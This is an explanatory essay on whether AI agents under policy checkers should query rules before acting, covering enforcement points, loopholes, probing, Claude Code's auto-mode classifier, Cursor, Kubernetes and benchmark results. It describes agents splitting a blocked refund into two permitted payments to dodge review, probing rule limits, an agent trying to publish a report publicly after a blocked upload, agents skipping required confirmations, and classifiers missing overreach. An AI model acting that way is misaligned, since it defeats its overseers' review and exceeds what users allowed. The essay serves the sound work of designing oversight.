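# Should governed agents be allowed to query the rules before they act?

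## What it means to query a rule before acting

People, firms and computer programs often act under rules that someone else wrote, and they can often ask about those rules before they act. A taxpayer can describe a planned sale to the tax authority and ask how the law applies to it. An AI system that handles customer complaints can ask the software that controls its payments whether it may pay a particular refund. Both are making an advance query, which means asking whether the rules permit a planned action before taking it.

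Answering such questions helps anyone who wants to comply, but also anyone looking for an action the rule-maker forgot to forbid, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single question which of the two is asking.

A governed agent is a person, firm or AI system whose actions fall under rules that someone else sets and enforces. That party is the governor, for example a company running an AI system, a tax authority or a regulator. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that look something up or change something. Paying a refund is a typical tool call.

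### The checker and the enforcement point

Software that governs AI agents usually has two parts. A policy checker compares a proposed action with the rule and returns yes, no or "needs approval". An enforcement point then lets the action through or stops it. This split is older than AI agents. The US standards institute NIST calls the two components the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard of the OpenID Foundation, sets the format of the messages between them. The enforcement point sends who wants to act, what the action is, what it acts on, and the circumstances. The checker returns true or false, and may add a reason. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, sells a version in which a gateway intercepts an agent's requests and a policy engine evaluates each one before the tool runs.

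The checker decides whether an action is allowed. A separate enforcement point queries it at the moment of action and stops the action if it isn't allowed. Callers can also query the same checker just to learn whether an action would be allowed, and Gazitt and colleagues expect some to do so.

The answer to a query does not by itself stop the agent from acting, though. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a design for governing company AI agents. They state that its guarantees hold only for operations that pass through an enforcement point. Any other operation gets no decision, not even the default refusal. If an agent could reach the payment system without going through the enforcement point, it could ask whether a payment was allowed, get a no, and pay anyway.

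### Four ways to find out

Suppose a company lets its customer-service agent refund up to $500 without approval, and the company owes one customer $700. The agent has four ways to find out what it may do.

The agent can read the rule, if the text is in its instructions or in a document it can open. It then learns the limit and can work out the answer for any amount. The governor learns nothing, and no money moves. But reading a rule does not hold the agent to it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructions in a prompt make violations less likely but cannot prevent them. The text may also differ from what the checker runs. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a manual page for the language in which AWS customers write such rules, contains a refund rule nearly the same as the one here. The English requirement limits refunds to "$500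 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500. An agent that had read only the English would believe it could refund exactly $500, and the checker would refuse.

The agent can describe the refund to the checker (this customer, this order, $700) and ask whether it is allowed. If the answer is no, the agent learns the verdict on that described action only. Again no money moves, but if the governor keeps a log, it now has a record that the agent was considering a $700 refund. The "pre-flight" check that Raghav and colleagues propose for AI agents is a query of this kind. Gazitt and colleagues note that the checker has to rely on its caller to send the correct values, so an agent that gets the customer or the amount wrong gets a correct verdict on a different refund.

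An agent that cannot query the rules can still learn what they forbid, one refusal at a time. It submits the real payment, and the enforcement point stops it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that holds every tool call until the decision arrives. A denial comes with a code (one code means that the amount exceeds a limit) and a plain-language explanation. The agent then knows at least as much as it would have learned from an advance query, and the governor sees a blocked attempt in the log. The two methods differ when the action is allowed. If the refund had been $400, a query would have returned a yes without moving any money, while the attempt would have paid it. An agent that cannot query therefore learns that an action is allowed only by taking it.

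The agent can instead request approval from a supervisor who has the power to grant it. This resembles a query, but approval resolves "missing authority, not missing information", as McGuinness (2026) puts it in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a draft extension of the OpenID standard. The agent could not reverse the $700 denial by adding to its description, because the permission does not exist until the supervisor creates it. Under the draft, the denial stands while the request is pending, and after approval the enforcement point queries the checker again before it lets anything through. So even before the money moves, a person has reviewed the case and the agent has gained a permission it lacked.

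Approval also lets the governor learn the most, because the supervisor can look at the order, the complaint and the history. But the supervisor may not take all of it in. Kaptein and colleagues question whether a reviewer with many requests, a lot of context and little time provides "meaningful oversight or a rubber stamp".

Besides yes and no, some checkers can answer that a human must authorize the action first. In Raghav and colleagues' design, this answer is a rule effect called "Approve", while an ordinary yes is "Allow". Uchibeke's specification calls it "ESCALATE", although the reference implementation does not yet include it. An agent that gets this answer to its $700 query knows at once that there is a legitimate way to proceed.

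### Two refunds of $350

If the checker returns a no, the agent can go to the supervisor, but it can also pay the customer $350 twice. If it asks about either payment, the checker returns a yes, because $350 is less than $500 and the rule doesn't limit how many refunds one customer may receive. AWS's sample rule would also allow both refunds, because its outcome depends only on the single request and the data that comes with it.

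Whether splitting the refund violates the limit depends on why the company set it. If the company wants a person to look at every case that costs it more than $500, the two payments defeat that purpose. But if its payment provider rejects single transfers above $500, the company would have told the agent to split the refund. The checker approves both payments in either case.

The written rule is the rule as stated or coded, and it determines what is formally permitted. Where the statement and the code disagree, as in AWS's example, the code determines what gets through. The intended rule is what the governor would permit if asked about the case with all the facts. Call the set of actions that the written rule permits *W* and the set that the governor would permit *I*. The two usually overlap a great deal, but neither contains the other. The gap is the part of *W* outside *I*, which consists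 of actions that the written rule permits and the intended rule does not. Lawyers usually call this a loophole. The opposite error is the part of *I* outside *W*, where the written rule blocks something harmless.

For a company that wants a person to review expensive cases, the refunds fall out like this:

| | The governor would permit it | The governor would not permit it |
|---|---|---|
| **The written rule permits it** | $300 to a customer owed $300 | $350 twice, with no review (the gap) |
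| **The written rule blocks it** | exactly $500, under a rule coded as "below 500" | $700 to a customer owed nothing |

The $700 refund from the example doesn't quite fit this table. The company owes the money and would presumably agree to pay it, but only after someone has reviewed the refund, and the approval route exists for such cases.

Legal theorists have long recognized both errors. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalization that serves a purpose but fits it imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen lets some reckless people drive and keeps some careful ones off the road. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, does not exclude bears or pigs. Schauer considers this misfit part of what makes something a rule. A decision-maker who set the generalization aside whenever it missed its purpose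 would be judging case by case, using the rule only as a rule of thumb. A supervisor can judge a refund this way, but the refund checker can't, because it compares a number with a limit and has no access to the limit's purpose.

Schauer also observes that officials can correct one of the two errors more easily than the other. Admitting the guide dog seems a smaller assertion of power than stretching the ban to cover bears. The reverse is true for a governed agent. An agent that passes up a permitted but doubtful refund claims no authority it lacks, but one that found a way to pay a blocked refund because it judged the refund harmless would be substituting its own judgment for the governor's.

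A governor can write a better rule. The sample credential in Uchibeke's paper limits an agent to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day, and AWS now offers conditions that refer to earlier events in the same session. A cap of $500 per customer per day would stop two $350 refunds on one afternoon, but it would also wrongly block a second same-day payment to a customer who is owed $300 on each of two separate orders.

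Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations companies care about are properties of a sequence of actions. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an external email sent right after reading confidential records may be a leak. A rule applied to one step at a time cannot catch this, and anyone writing rules for whole sequences has to anticipate many more cases.

### What a yes is worth

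A policy checker reports only whether the written rule allows an action. A yes means the action is in *W*, but neither a yes nor a no shows whether the governor would approve of it.

*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) uses a hierarchy of policies, due to Carlson, to explain how employees misuse access that they legitimately hold. The top level is an imaginary "Ideal Oracle", which can answer any query about who wants to do what, to which object, and with what intention. A lower level is the policy as someone actually configured it on a machine. In the paper's example, the hospital's real rule is that Yasmin may read medical records in order to treat patients. The computer can recognize only an account and an action, so the configured rule is that the account "yasmin" may read medical records. If Yasmin reads them in order to sell the contents to an insurer,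 the machine allows it, although the Ideal Oracle would forbid it. A governed agent can query only the machine, so it learns the configured rule, which may differ from the intended one.

More careful drafting narrows the gap between a written policy and appropriate behaviour but does not close it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a new policy for each task. Even the tightest policy in the paper's diagram allows somewhat more than appropriate behaviour, because appropriateness can depend on things that are hard to specify exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

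How far an agent can rely on a yes also depends on how it came to ask. The chance that a yes conceals a gap is

P(gap | yes) = P(in *W* but outside *I*) / P(in *W*),

where the probabilities run over the actions that the agent actually puts to the checker. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent asks about 1,000 refunds just as customers request them, that the checker permits 900, and that the company would object to 9 of those. A yes is then misleading one time in a hundred. Now suppose that the agent asks only about substitutes for refunds that the checker has just refused, and that the company would object to half of the ones that pass. The rule and the checker are the same as before, and a yes is worth about as much as a coin toss. An honest agent can land in this position too, simply by being persistent on a customer's behalf.

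### What a governor has to decide

A governor can allow some queries and refuse others, so whether agents should be allowed to ask is too coarse a question to settle. The governor has to decide who may ask, about what, how often, and how much to reveal in reply.

The choice of who may query the rules affects secrecy. Gazitt and colleagues recommend that the checker authenticate its callers, partly because a malicious caller could send many requests to work out which policies the checker holds. This is called probing, which means sending many queries to learn where a rule's limits lie rather than to find out whether a particular planned action is allowed. Authentication keeps out unauthorized callers but does not stop an authorized agent from sending many queries.

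A governor could let an agent ask only about an action it is about to take, or also about hypothetical ones. The OpenID standard goes further by adding optional search functions, which list the actions a given user may take or the resources the user may act on. It also lets a caller put many questions in one message, so a limit on how often an agent may ask has to count questions rather than messages.

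Perhaps the hardest choice is what the answer should contain. A checker can return a denial with no reason. It can also give different people different reasons. In one of the standard's examples, the administrator receives the identifier of the policy that the request failed, while the user receives only "Insufficient privileges" and advice to contact the administrator. Or the checker can give the refund agent the specific rule, that payments of more than $500 need a supervisor's approval. This is useful to an agent trying to help its customer, but it also gives the exact limit to an agent that would rather avoid the supervisor.

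## How agent systems answer before an action runs

By late 2026, software companies had settled these questions in several ways. Some systems provide a separate interface where the agent can ask the policy checker about a planned action without attempting it. Anthropic's and Cursor's coding agents instead attempt the action, and a second model reviews it before it runs. If the action is refused, the agent receives a reason.

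### A separate channel for questions

The policy checker in Raghav and colleagues' design for governing company agents has three uses. Enforcement points call it for every governed action, and only those calls produce binding decisions. Auditors can run it over records of past events to see what a draft policy would have blocked. Agents can also call it separately, as a pre-flight check before they commit to an action.

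Querying the rules counts as an action. A sample policy in the paper gives AI agents permission to evaluate policies through the pre-flight interface, so a governor who doesn't want an agent to query the rules can leave that permission out. The same policy limits these calls to 50 per run and logs them.

A check for the refund agent would go roughly like this. The agent sends the checker the details of a planned $350 payment, the limiter adds one to the run's count, the logger writes an entry, and the checker answers. If the agent then submits the payment, the enforcement point has the checker evaluate it from scratch. The agent can't show the earlier answer to the payment system as proof of permission, because Raghav and colleagues rule out treating advisory answers as credentials.

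Besides the record of intended actions, they think the queries help with planning, because an agent that knows the limits can work within them. They also name a "policy-probing risk". One response is the cap on calls, and another is to leave out details the agent doesn't need, such as which policy matched. This makes the answers safer but less useful. An agent that is told only that a $700 refund isn't allowed can't tell whether the problem was the amount, the customer or something else, and it may use several more of its 50 calls to find out.

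Raghav and colleagues, who all work at the vendor SuperAgentX AI, have not tested any of this. Their benchmark of 1,400 scenarios measures whether the checker reaches the right decision, which it did in 94.1% of them, but the pre-flight check is among the extensions they only propose. They also give no reason for the figure of 50.

The same appendix gives a sample rule for persistent agents. An agent needs human approval for any further action once it has failed more than 12 times in a row, used more than two million tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and probed outside its scope at least once. All three conditions must hold, so the rule would not apply to a persistent agent that stayed within its scope.

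### Refusals that come with a reason

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the developer has to approve most of these actions. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, does this instead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published on the mode's launch day, 24 March, described it as an alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions.

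In Claude Code, the agent proposes a tool call without first asking whether it's allowed. Anthropic describes a fixed order for deciding what happens to the call. Explicit rules apply first, and the developer or the company can use them to list actions to allow, deny or refer to a person. Most reads, and edits inside the project folder, then pass without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason.

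The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved. The classifier has an advantage over a separate channel for questions because it reviews the command that is about to run instead of relying on the agent's description of its plan.

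When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that, and the user had to say what to do next.

Some blocks are easy to clear. The classifier blocks a command to delete a folder if the folder is given only as a variable that the conversation never defines, because nobody can tell what would be deleted. The block clears when Claude runs the command again with the actual path, which shows what will be deleted, even though the deletion itself may be the same.

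Refusals have become more informative during 2026. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that the reason given in most sessions is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scored each action for severity and wrote no explanation. Anthropic's current documentation shows refusals that name the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration" or "Production Deploy", and a command that prints the rule's full wording. The default rules were never secret, but the label now identifies which of them applied.

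These rules are written in ordinary language, and the classifier applies them in light of what the user asked for, so it comes closer to judging the intended rule than a refund checker that compares a number with a limit. It also makes mistakes that a numerical check wouldn't. In Anthropic's tests from the spring, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred permission that the user hadn't given. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The fact that an action goes through is therefore only weak evidence that the user would approve of it, and 52 cases are too few to estimate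 the miss rate precisely.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve actions again. The session limit applies even when an agent's blocked attempts are scattered among permitted ones. Users can't change either limit.

It's unclear how much protection the person adds. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they were working through routine requests. Someone who sees a prompt only because the classifier has just blocked three actions may well read it more carefully, which the study didn't test.

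Some runs, such as a job that a script starts overnight, have no person to ask. In the spring, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. The agent can therefore keep attempting actions and being refused after an interactive session would have paused.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has made a similar choice. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a small classifier model that reviews actions not already covered by a list of permitted commands or by a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can open files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a script is safe can depend on the script's contents. When it blocks an action, it explains why to the agent,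 which can often narrow the action or choose another tool.

Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that agents usually carry on without help after a refusal, but not whether the user would have approved of what the agent did instead.

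### Older checks in ordinary software

Cloud software has let people query permissions in advance for much longer, though mostly human administrators. In October 2013, AWS launched a simulator for IAM, the system that controls who may do what in an AWS account (AWS, 2013). The administrator picks a user and a list of actions, and the simulator returns "allowed" or "denied" for each without sending a real request.

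According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the tool also identifies the statement that allowed or denied the action, so that the administrator can fix a mistake. For rules that an organization sets above all its accounts, the simulator reports whether they allow the action but withholds the matching statements "for security reasons". It also doesn't reveal which missing facts those rules would have needed. Using the simulator requires a permission that AWS tells customers to grant separately.

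Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, lets users check whether they may perform an action in three ways. The simplest is a command, "can-i", that returns yes or no. In the example in Kubernetes' *Authorization*, a user may create a deployment (a running copy of some software) in the development area but not in the production area. The command follows a principle stated in Kubernetes' reference page *SelfSubjectAccessReview*, that users "should always be able to check whether they can perform an action". Administrators can also check whether someone else may perform an action.

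A user can also request a list of everything they may do in one area. Kubernetes' *SelfSubjectRulesReview* returns such a list, but it may be incomplete. An interface can use it to hide buttons the user isn't allowed to press, but other systems should not base authorization decisions on it.

A yes from "can-i" means only that this user may create deployments there. Kubernetes also has rules about what a deployment contains, and it applies those once it has the actual request, so it can still reject a particular deployment from a user who has permission to create them.

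The dry run covers this second group of rules. The user submits the complete request, marked as a dry run, and the server processes it as usual but doesn't save the result. *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design document, sets the goal of making the response as close as possible to the real one. The user gets back either the finished object, including any changes the server's rules made, or the error that the real request would have caused.

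Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that an earlier kind of dry run, which ran entirely on the user's machine, missed errors that only the server could detect. An agent that consults its own copy of the rules has the same problem.

Companies can plug their own checking programs into Kubernetes, and some of these change things elsewhere as they run. A server-side dry run that called them would make real changes, so Kubernetes refuses a dry run unless every program involved has declared that it has no such side effects.

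### What each answer gives away

| Design | What a refusal reveals | Does a yes bind? | Limit on asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flight check (Raghav and colleagues) | The verdict, without the matched policy | No | 50 calls per run, in the example |
| Claude Code auto mode | Usually the name of the matched rule | Yes, the action runs | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Cursor Auto-review | A written explanation | Yes, the action runs | None described |
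| AWS policy simulator | The deciding statement, except in organization-wide rules | No | Needs a permission |
| Kubernetes "can-i" | Yes or no | No | None described; open to all users |
| Kubernetes dry run | The error that the real request would cause | No | None described |

Whether an answer is binding depends on who asks for it. In Claude Code and Cursor, the review happens at the enforcement point, so a yes permits the action. In Kubernetes, both users and other servers can query the same checker. Users receive the answer only as information, while other servers use it to allow or block a request.

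The limit proposed by Raghav and colleagues would count every question, so an honest agent with a long task could run out. Anthropic counts only refusals, so an agent that keeps to the rules can work for hours without reaching a limit. Counting only refusals has a weakness as a defence against probing, because an agent also learns something about a rule from each action that succeeds.

The designs also differ in who sees the record. Raghav and colleagues want a log that the agents it covers can't reach and that no one can alter unnoticed. In Claude Code, the record goes first to the developer, who can open a list of denied actions and mark one for retry. A company can also capture the exact commands automatically. The list used to show only Claude's description of a shell command, so a developer who relied on the list was reading the agent's own account of what it had tried. It now shows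 the command as well.

Checking permissions can itself raise suspicion. Elastic's *Kubernetes Suspicious Self-Subject Review*, a rule for security monitoring software, raises a medium-severity alert when a service account (an identity that a program uses) checks its own permissions. Elastic calls this "highly unusual behavior" for anything other than a human, and a possible sign that an intruder has stolen the account and wants to know what it can do. An AI agent that ran under a service account and checked before each action would set off the alert constantly. A company that wanted its agents to check would have to switch the alert off for them, and would then lose a way to notice a stolen account.

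### Why the enforcement point has to check again

An advance answer can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose a company caps refunds at $500 per customer per day. At ten o'clock an agent asks whether it may refund a customer $350, and the checker returns a yes. Five minutes later a second agent refunds the same customer $300 for another order. If the first agent then relies on the earlier answer and pays the $350, the day's total is $650, which is over the cap even though the answer was correct when given and neither agent did anything wrong.

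Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied a related version in AI agents, in which the agent checks a file or a response from another program and acts on it after it has changed. They wrote 66 realistic tasks and tried three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the action. Together, these reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. This modest gain suggests that an agent can't be relied on to keep its own information fresh. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

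The reliable remedy is to have the enforcement point check the action when it arrives, whatever answer the agent received earlier. In the refund example, that check would count the $300 and stop the $350 refund.

If two payments arrive at the same moment, each might pass the check before the system has recorded the other. Kubernetes handles a similar problem with limits on how much computing a team may use. It subtracts the requested amount during the check and corrects the balance later if the request fails. A dry run must not subtract anything, or people could use up a team's allowance just by asking. A dry run therefore can't reserve any of the allowance, and whoever gets a yes may find it gone a moment later.

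The rules can change as well as the facts. Kubernetes can use an outside program to decide whether to allow a request, and by default it stores that program's approvals for five minutes and its denials for 30 seconds. If an administrator withdraws someone's access in that program, Kubernetes may keep accepting their requests for up to five minutes, because the enforcement point checks each request against a stored answer. Administrators can shorten these times or turn the storage off, but Kubernetes then has to consult the outside program more often.

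In Claude Code, a rule can disappear without anyone withdrawing it. If a developer writes "don't push" (don't upload the code to the shared repository), the classifier blocks pushes as long as it finds that instruction in the conversation, which it rereads at each check. Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and the instruction may be lost. Anthropic recommends a formal deny rule for any restriction that has to hold.

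The action may also change after review. Developers can add small programs that edit a tool call before it runs. If one alters the call after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the action because the verdict applied to a different command. Claude Code also discards a verdict if, during the check, the developer switches to a permission mode that wouldn't have required one.

A language model used as the checker can answer the same request differently even when nothing else has changed. Gomes and McPeak ran the same test cases repeatedly to find ones that the classifier decided inconsistently, for example by allowing a case six times and blocking it four. They usually traced the inconsistency to an instruction that was too vague, and tightened it. A pre-flight yes from such a checker would only predict what the enforcement point will decide, even if the agent acted on it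 immediately.

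## The argument for letting agents ask

An advance answer can go out of date, and the enforcement point has to check the action again anyway, so a governor needs a good reason to offer one. The case for doing so rests on four claims:

1. An agent can comply with a rule only if it can tell how the rule applies to the act it is planning.
2. Many violations are mistakes, and an answer would prevent them.
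3. A question shows the governor an intended act before it does any harm.
4. More agents will use the answers to comply than to exploit gaps.

Each claim faces a serious objection, and the experiments so far bear mostly on the claim about mistakes.

### Telling how a rule applies to one act

Many rules depend on facts outside their text, such as whether the customer has confirmed a change or has already received a refund today. An agent can't work out the answer just by reading these rules, as it can with a $500 limit on refunds.

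Agents that have read a rule also often fail to apply it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), customer-service agents handled an outage under a policy they could look up with a tool. The policy required them to offer a 30-day extension first and, if the customer declined, a 50% credit. The agents retrieved the policy in nearly every trial, but when the customer declined the extension and demanded a refund, they offered the credit in only 14 to 20 of 30 trials, depending on the system's design.

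Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much it helps to tell an agent what the rules imply for the current request. Each simulated project had ten steps, such as sending out a request for quotes and choosing a vendor. The agent had to carry out each step once, when the user asked for it, and only after the steps it depended on. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again in ways that looked like new orders. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no errors.

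| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist of all steps | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| A verdict on the current request | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The verdict, plus blocking of forbidden steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The verdict came from a separate module, which worked out which step the user meant and reported, for example, that it was already done. An advance query would return roughly the same information, but here the agent received it without asking. The checklist contained the same facts, yet agents that had it sometimes repeated a step it marked as done. This supports the first claim fairly well, at least for agents that don't reason before each turn. With reasoning, none of the differences between neighbouring rows was statistically significant. Qwen3-235B dates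 from 2025, so today's strongest agents may gain less from a verdict than the table suggests.

A wrong verdict can also mislead an agent. When another model reworded the users' requests, the module still identified the right step on nearly 98% of turns. But at about one error every forty turns, a 44-turn project is likely to include at least one, and agents tended to obey wrong verdicts. Success with verdicts fell from 92% to 58%, while success with the checklist hardly changed.

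Doing nothing satisfies only rules that forbid things, which answers the objection that an agent in doubt can always comply that way. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow procedure manuals, found that 76% of failed checks came from required steps that the agent skipped. In its customer-service tasks, the forbidden action that agents took most often was transferring the customer to a human too early. An agent that skips steps or hands off the customer whenever it is unsure would break such rules more often.

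### Violations that an answer would prevent

Some violations have little to do with uncertainty about the rule. *Concordat* (2026) studied booking agents that had to get a clear yes from the customer before changing anything. Simulated customers pressed them to hurry, with lines such as "just do it and stop asking". Ordinary agents broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with the model Haiku and in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1. The rule is simple, so these agents probably knew what it required. An agent that skips a confirmation because the customer is impatient is unlikely to pause and query a policy checker.

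Agents can also know the right decision and still act too early. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the best configuration scored 97.7% on the agent's decision alone, but between 60% and 66% when the agent also had to investigate and act through tools, and establish every requirement before acting. An agent that already decides this well would gain little from a plain yes or no, but could gain a good deal from an answer that named the requirement still missing.

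In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) break down what agents need after a refusal. LeanGuard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail, airline and telecom customers. LeanGuard refused 1,613 calls because they broke a rule. In 534 of these, the agent should have used one of its own tools but had usually tried to operate the customer's phone directly. Another 298 needed an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, 252 had a wrong detail, 191 repeated something already done, and 185 lacked the customer's approval.

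Agents requested something the rules prohibited entirely in only 153 calls, fewer than one in ten. In 79% of cases, the agent could properly have done something else. These figures count repeated calls separately, and the largest group reflects a peculiarity of the telecom tasks. Still, most of the refused calls look like mistakes that the right information could correct.

The experiment also tested whether the information helps. In one condition, an agent whose call was refused learned only that the call hadn't run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had failed and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

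| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Refusals followed by the same forbidden call | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The rise in corrected actions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the rise in task success was not (p = 0.13). Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without any guard. Blocking lowered that rate by 3.8 percentage points when refusals were bare and by 1.8 when they came with reasons, and only the first drop was significant. Giving a reason clearly reduces wasted attempts, but it is unclear whether it helps agents serve more customers.

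The largest model did worse when refusals came with reasons, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%. Sankar and colleagues attribute this to chance, and their evidence is convincing. In 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only under bare refusals, the agent in the other condition never received a refusal, so the hint can't have caused the failure. But each task ran only once per condition, and the same noise affects the gains of the other four models.

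More capable agents also seem to benefit from a guard that returns an explanation when it blocks a call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that blocks a call with a message naming the missing prerequisite or the next question to ask. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the verifier raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points for three frontier agents, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gains don't show how much the message contributed, because the blocking itself may also have helped.

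Sapien, a system by Tiffany and colleagues, discloses more than LeanGuard does. It shows the agent the whole policy before the agent starts, and when it blocks an action, it shows the exact condition that failed, including its code. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in applications such as GitHub and Notion, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On the shorter tasks of AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denied calls led to an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed.

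The difference seems to come from what the policy blocked. On AgentDojo, the policy usually blocked the task's main action, which had no substitute, and sometimes the policy itself was wrong. One policy required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Even an agent that knows exactly why such a rule stopped it may have no way to finish the task.

Sapien's evaluation had no condition with bare refusals, so it can't show how much the visible policy helped agents recover. But one of its comparisons suggests that a visible rule prevents attempts to break it. On AgentDojo, agents that could see a simple list of permitted tools tried a forbidden tool only once across all four models.

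Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of information and blocking on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 39% of tasks without help, 52% when it could see the record of what the rules required, 49% when it received a notice it could override, and 54% when the system blocked violations. Most of the improvement therefore came from information. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B rarely attempted a forbidden change, and blocking made no difference to it. Letting an agent ask about the rules can only help if the agent would otherwise have got something wrong.

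### Answers that nobody asked for

All the agents in these experiments received information without asking for it, through a refusal, a visible policy or an automatic verdict. No published experiment seems to give agents a separate way to ask questions, like the pre-flight check that Raghav and colleagues propose, and measure whether they use it and break fewer rules.

A few studies come close. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) defines a condition in which bank agents look up the policy manual on demand, but it reports results only for agents that had the full manual in their instructions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a guide that locks each tool until the agent has met all its prerequisites and directs the agent's next step. It does this whether or not the agent is unsure. Sapien includes a function that checks a proposed call without changing anything, as an advance query must, but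 the software around the agent calls this function and the agent can't.

*Gecko* (2026) goes further by letting its agents try tool calls in a simulation and get feedback before they act for real. A judge checks their work against the policy but also assesses the rest of the task, so the feedback isn't specifically about whether an action is allowed.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes scripted agents that ask questions, but about hidden facts rather than rules. A script that always asked before deciding, and heeded the warning it got, had no unsafe outcomes. Another script asked only when the answer would change its choice. It asked in every case, in about 27% of cases, or never, depending on how well the visible information already pointed to the safe option. Neither script shows whether a language model would ask at the right times.

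Results from refusals may overstate what a question channel would achieve, because a refusal reaches every agent that attempts a forbidden action, while a question helps only an agent that notices it is unsure. The agents in *Concordat* apparently saw nothing to ask about. The results may also understate the benefit, because a refusal arrives when the agent is about to act, perhaps after it has promised the customer a refund, while a question can come before the promise.

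### Refusals that lead nowhere

Blocking an agent's action might do damage beyond the failure of that action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, suggests why. Refusals are rare in the examples a model learns to act from. A model that has just been refused, with no alternative on offer, is therefore in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another mistake, which may lead to another refusal.

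Dantas and colleagues borrow the mathematics from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. If the system errs with probability *ε* at each of *T* steps, and one error doesn't make the next more likely, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to *Tε*. But if an error leads to situations that the demonstrations never covered, the number can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε*. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that gives 0.2 errors in the first case and up to 4 in the second, ignoring constants. The second figure is an upper bound, and the actual number may be far lower. They present the idea as their own hypothesis and note that none of the studies they reviewed tests it.

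Even if the hypothesis is right, it isn't clear that a question channel would help. An answer of "no" could be just as unfamiliar to the model as a blocked action. Under the hypothesis, the important factor is whether the agent learns of another way to proceed.

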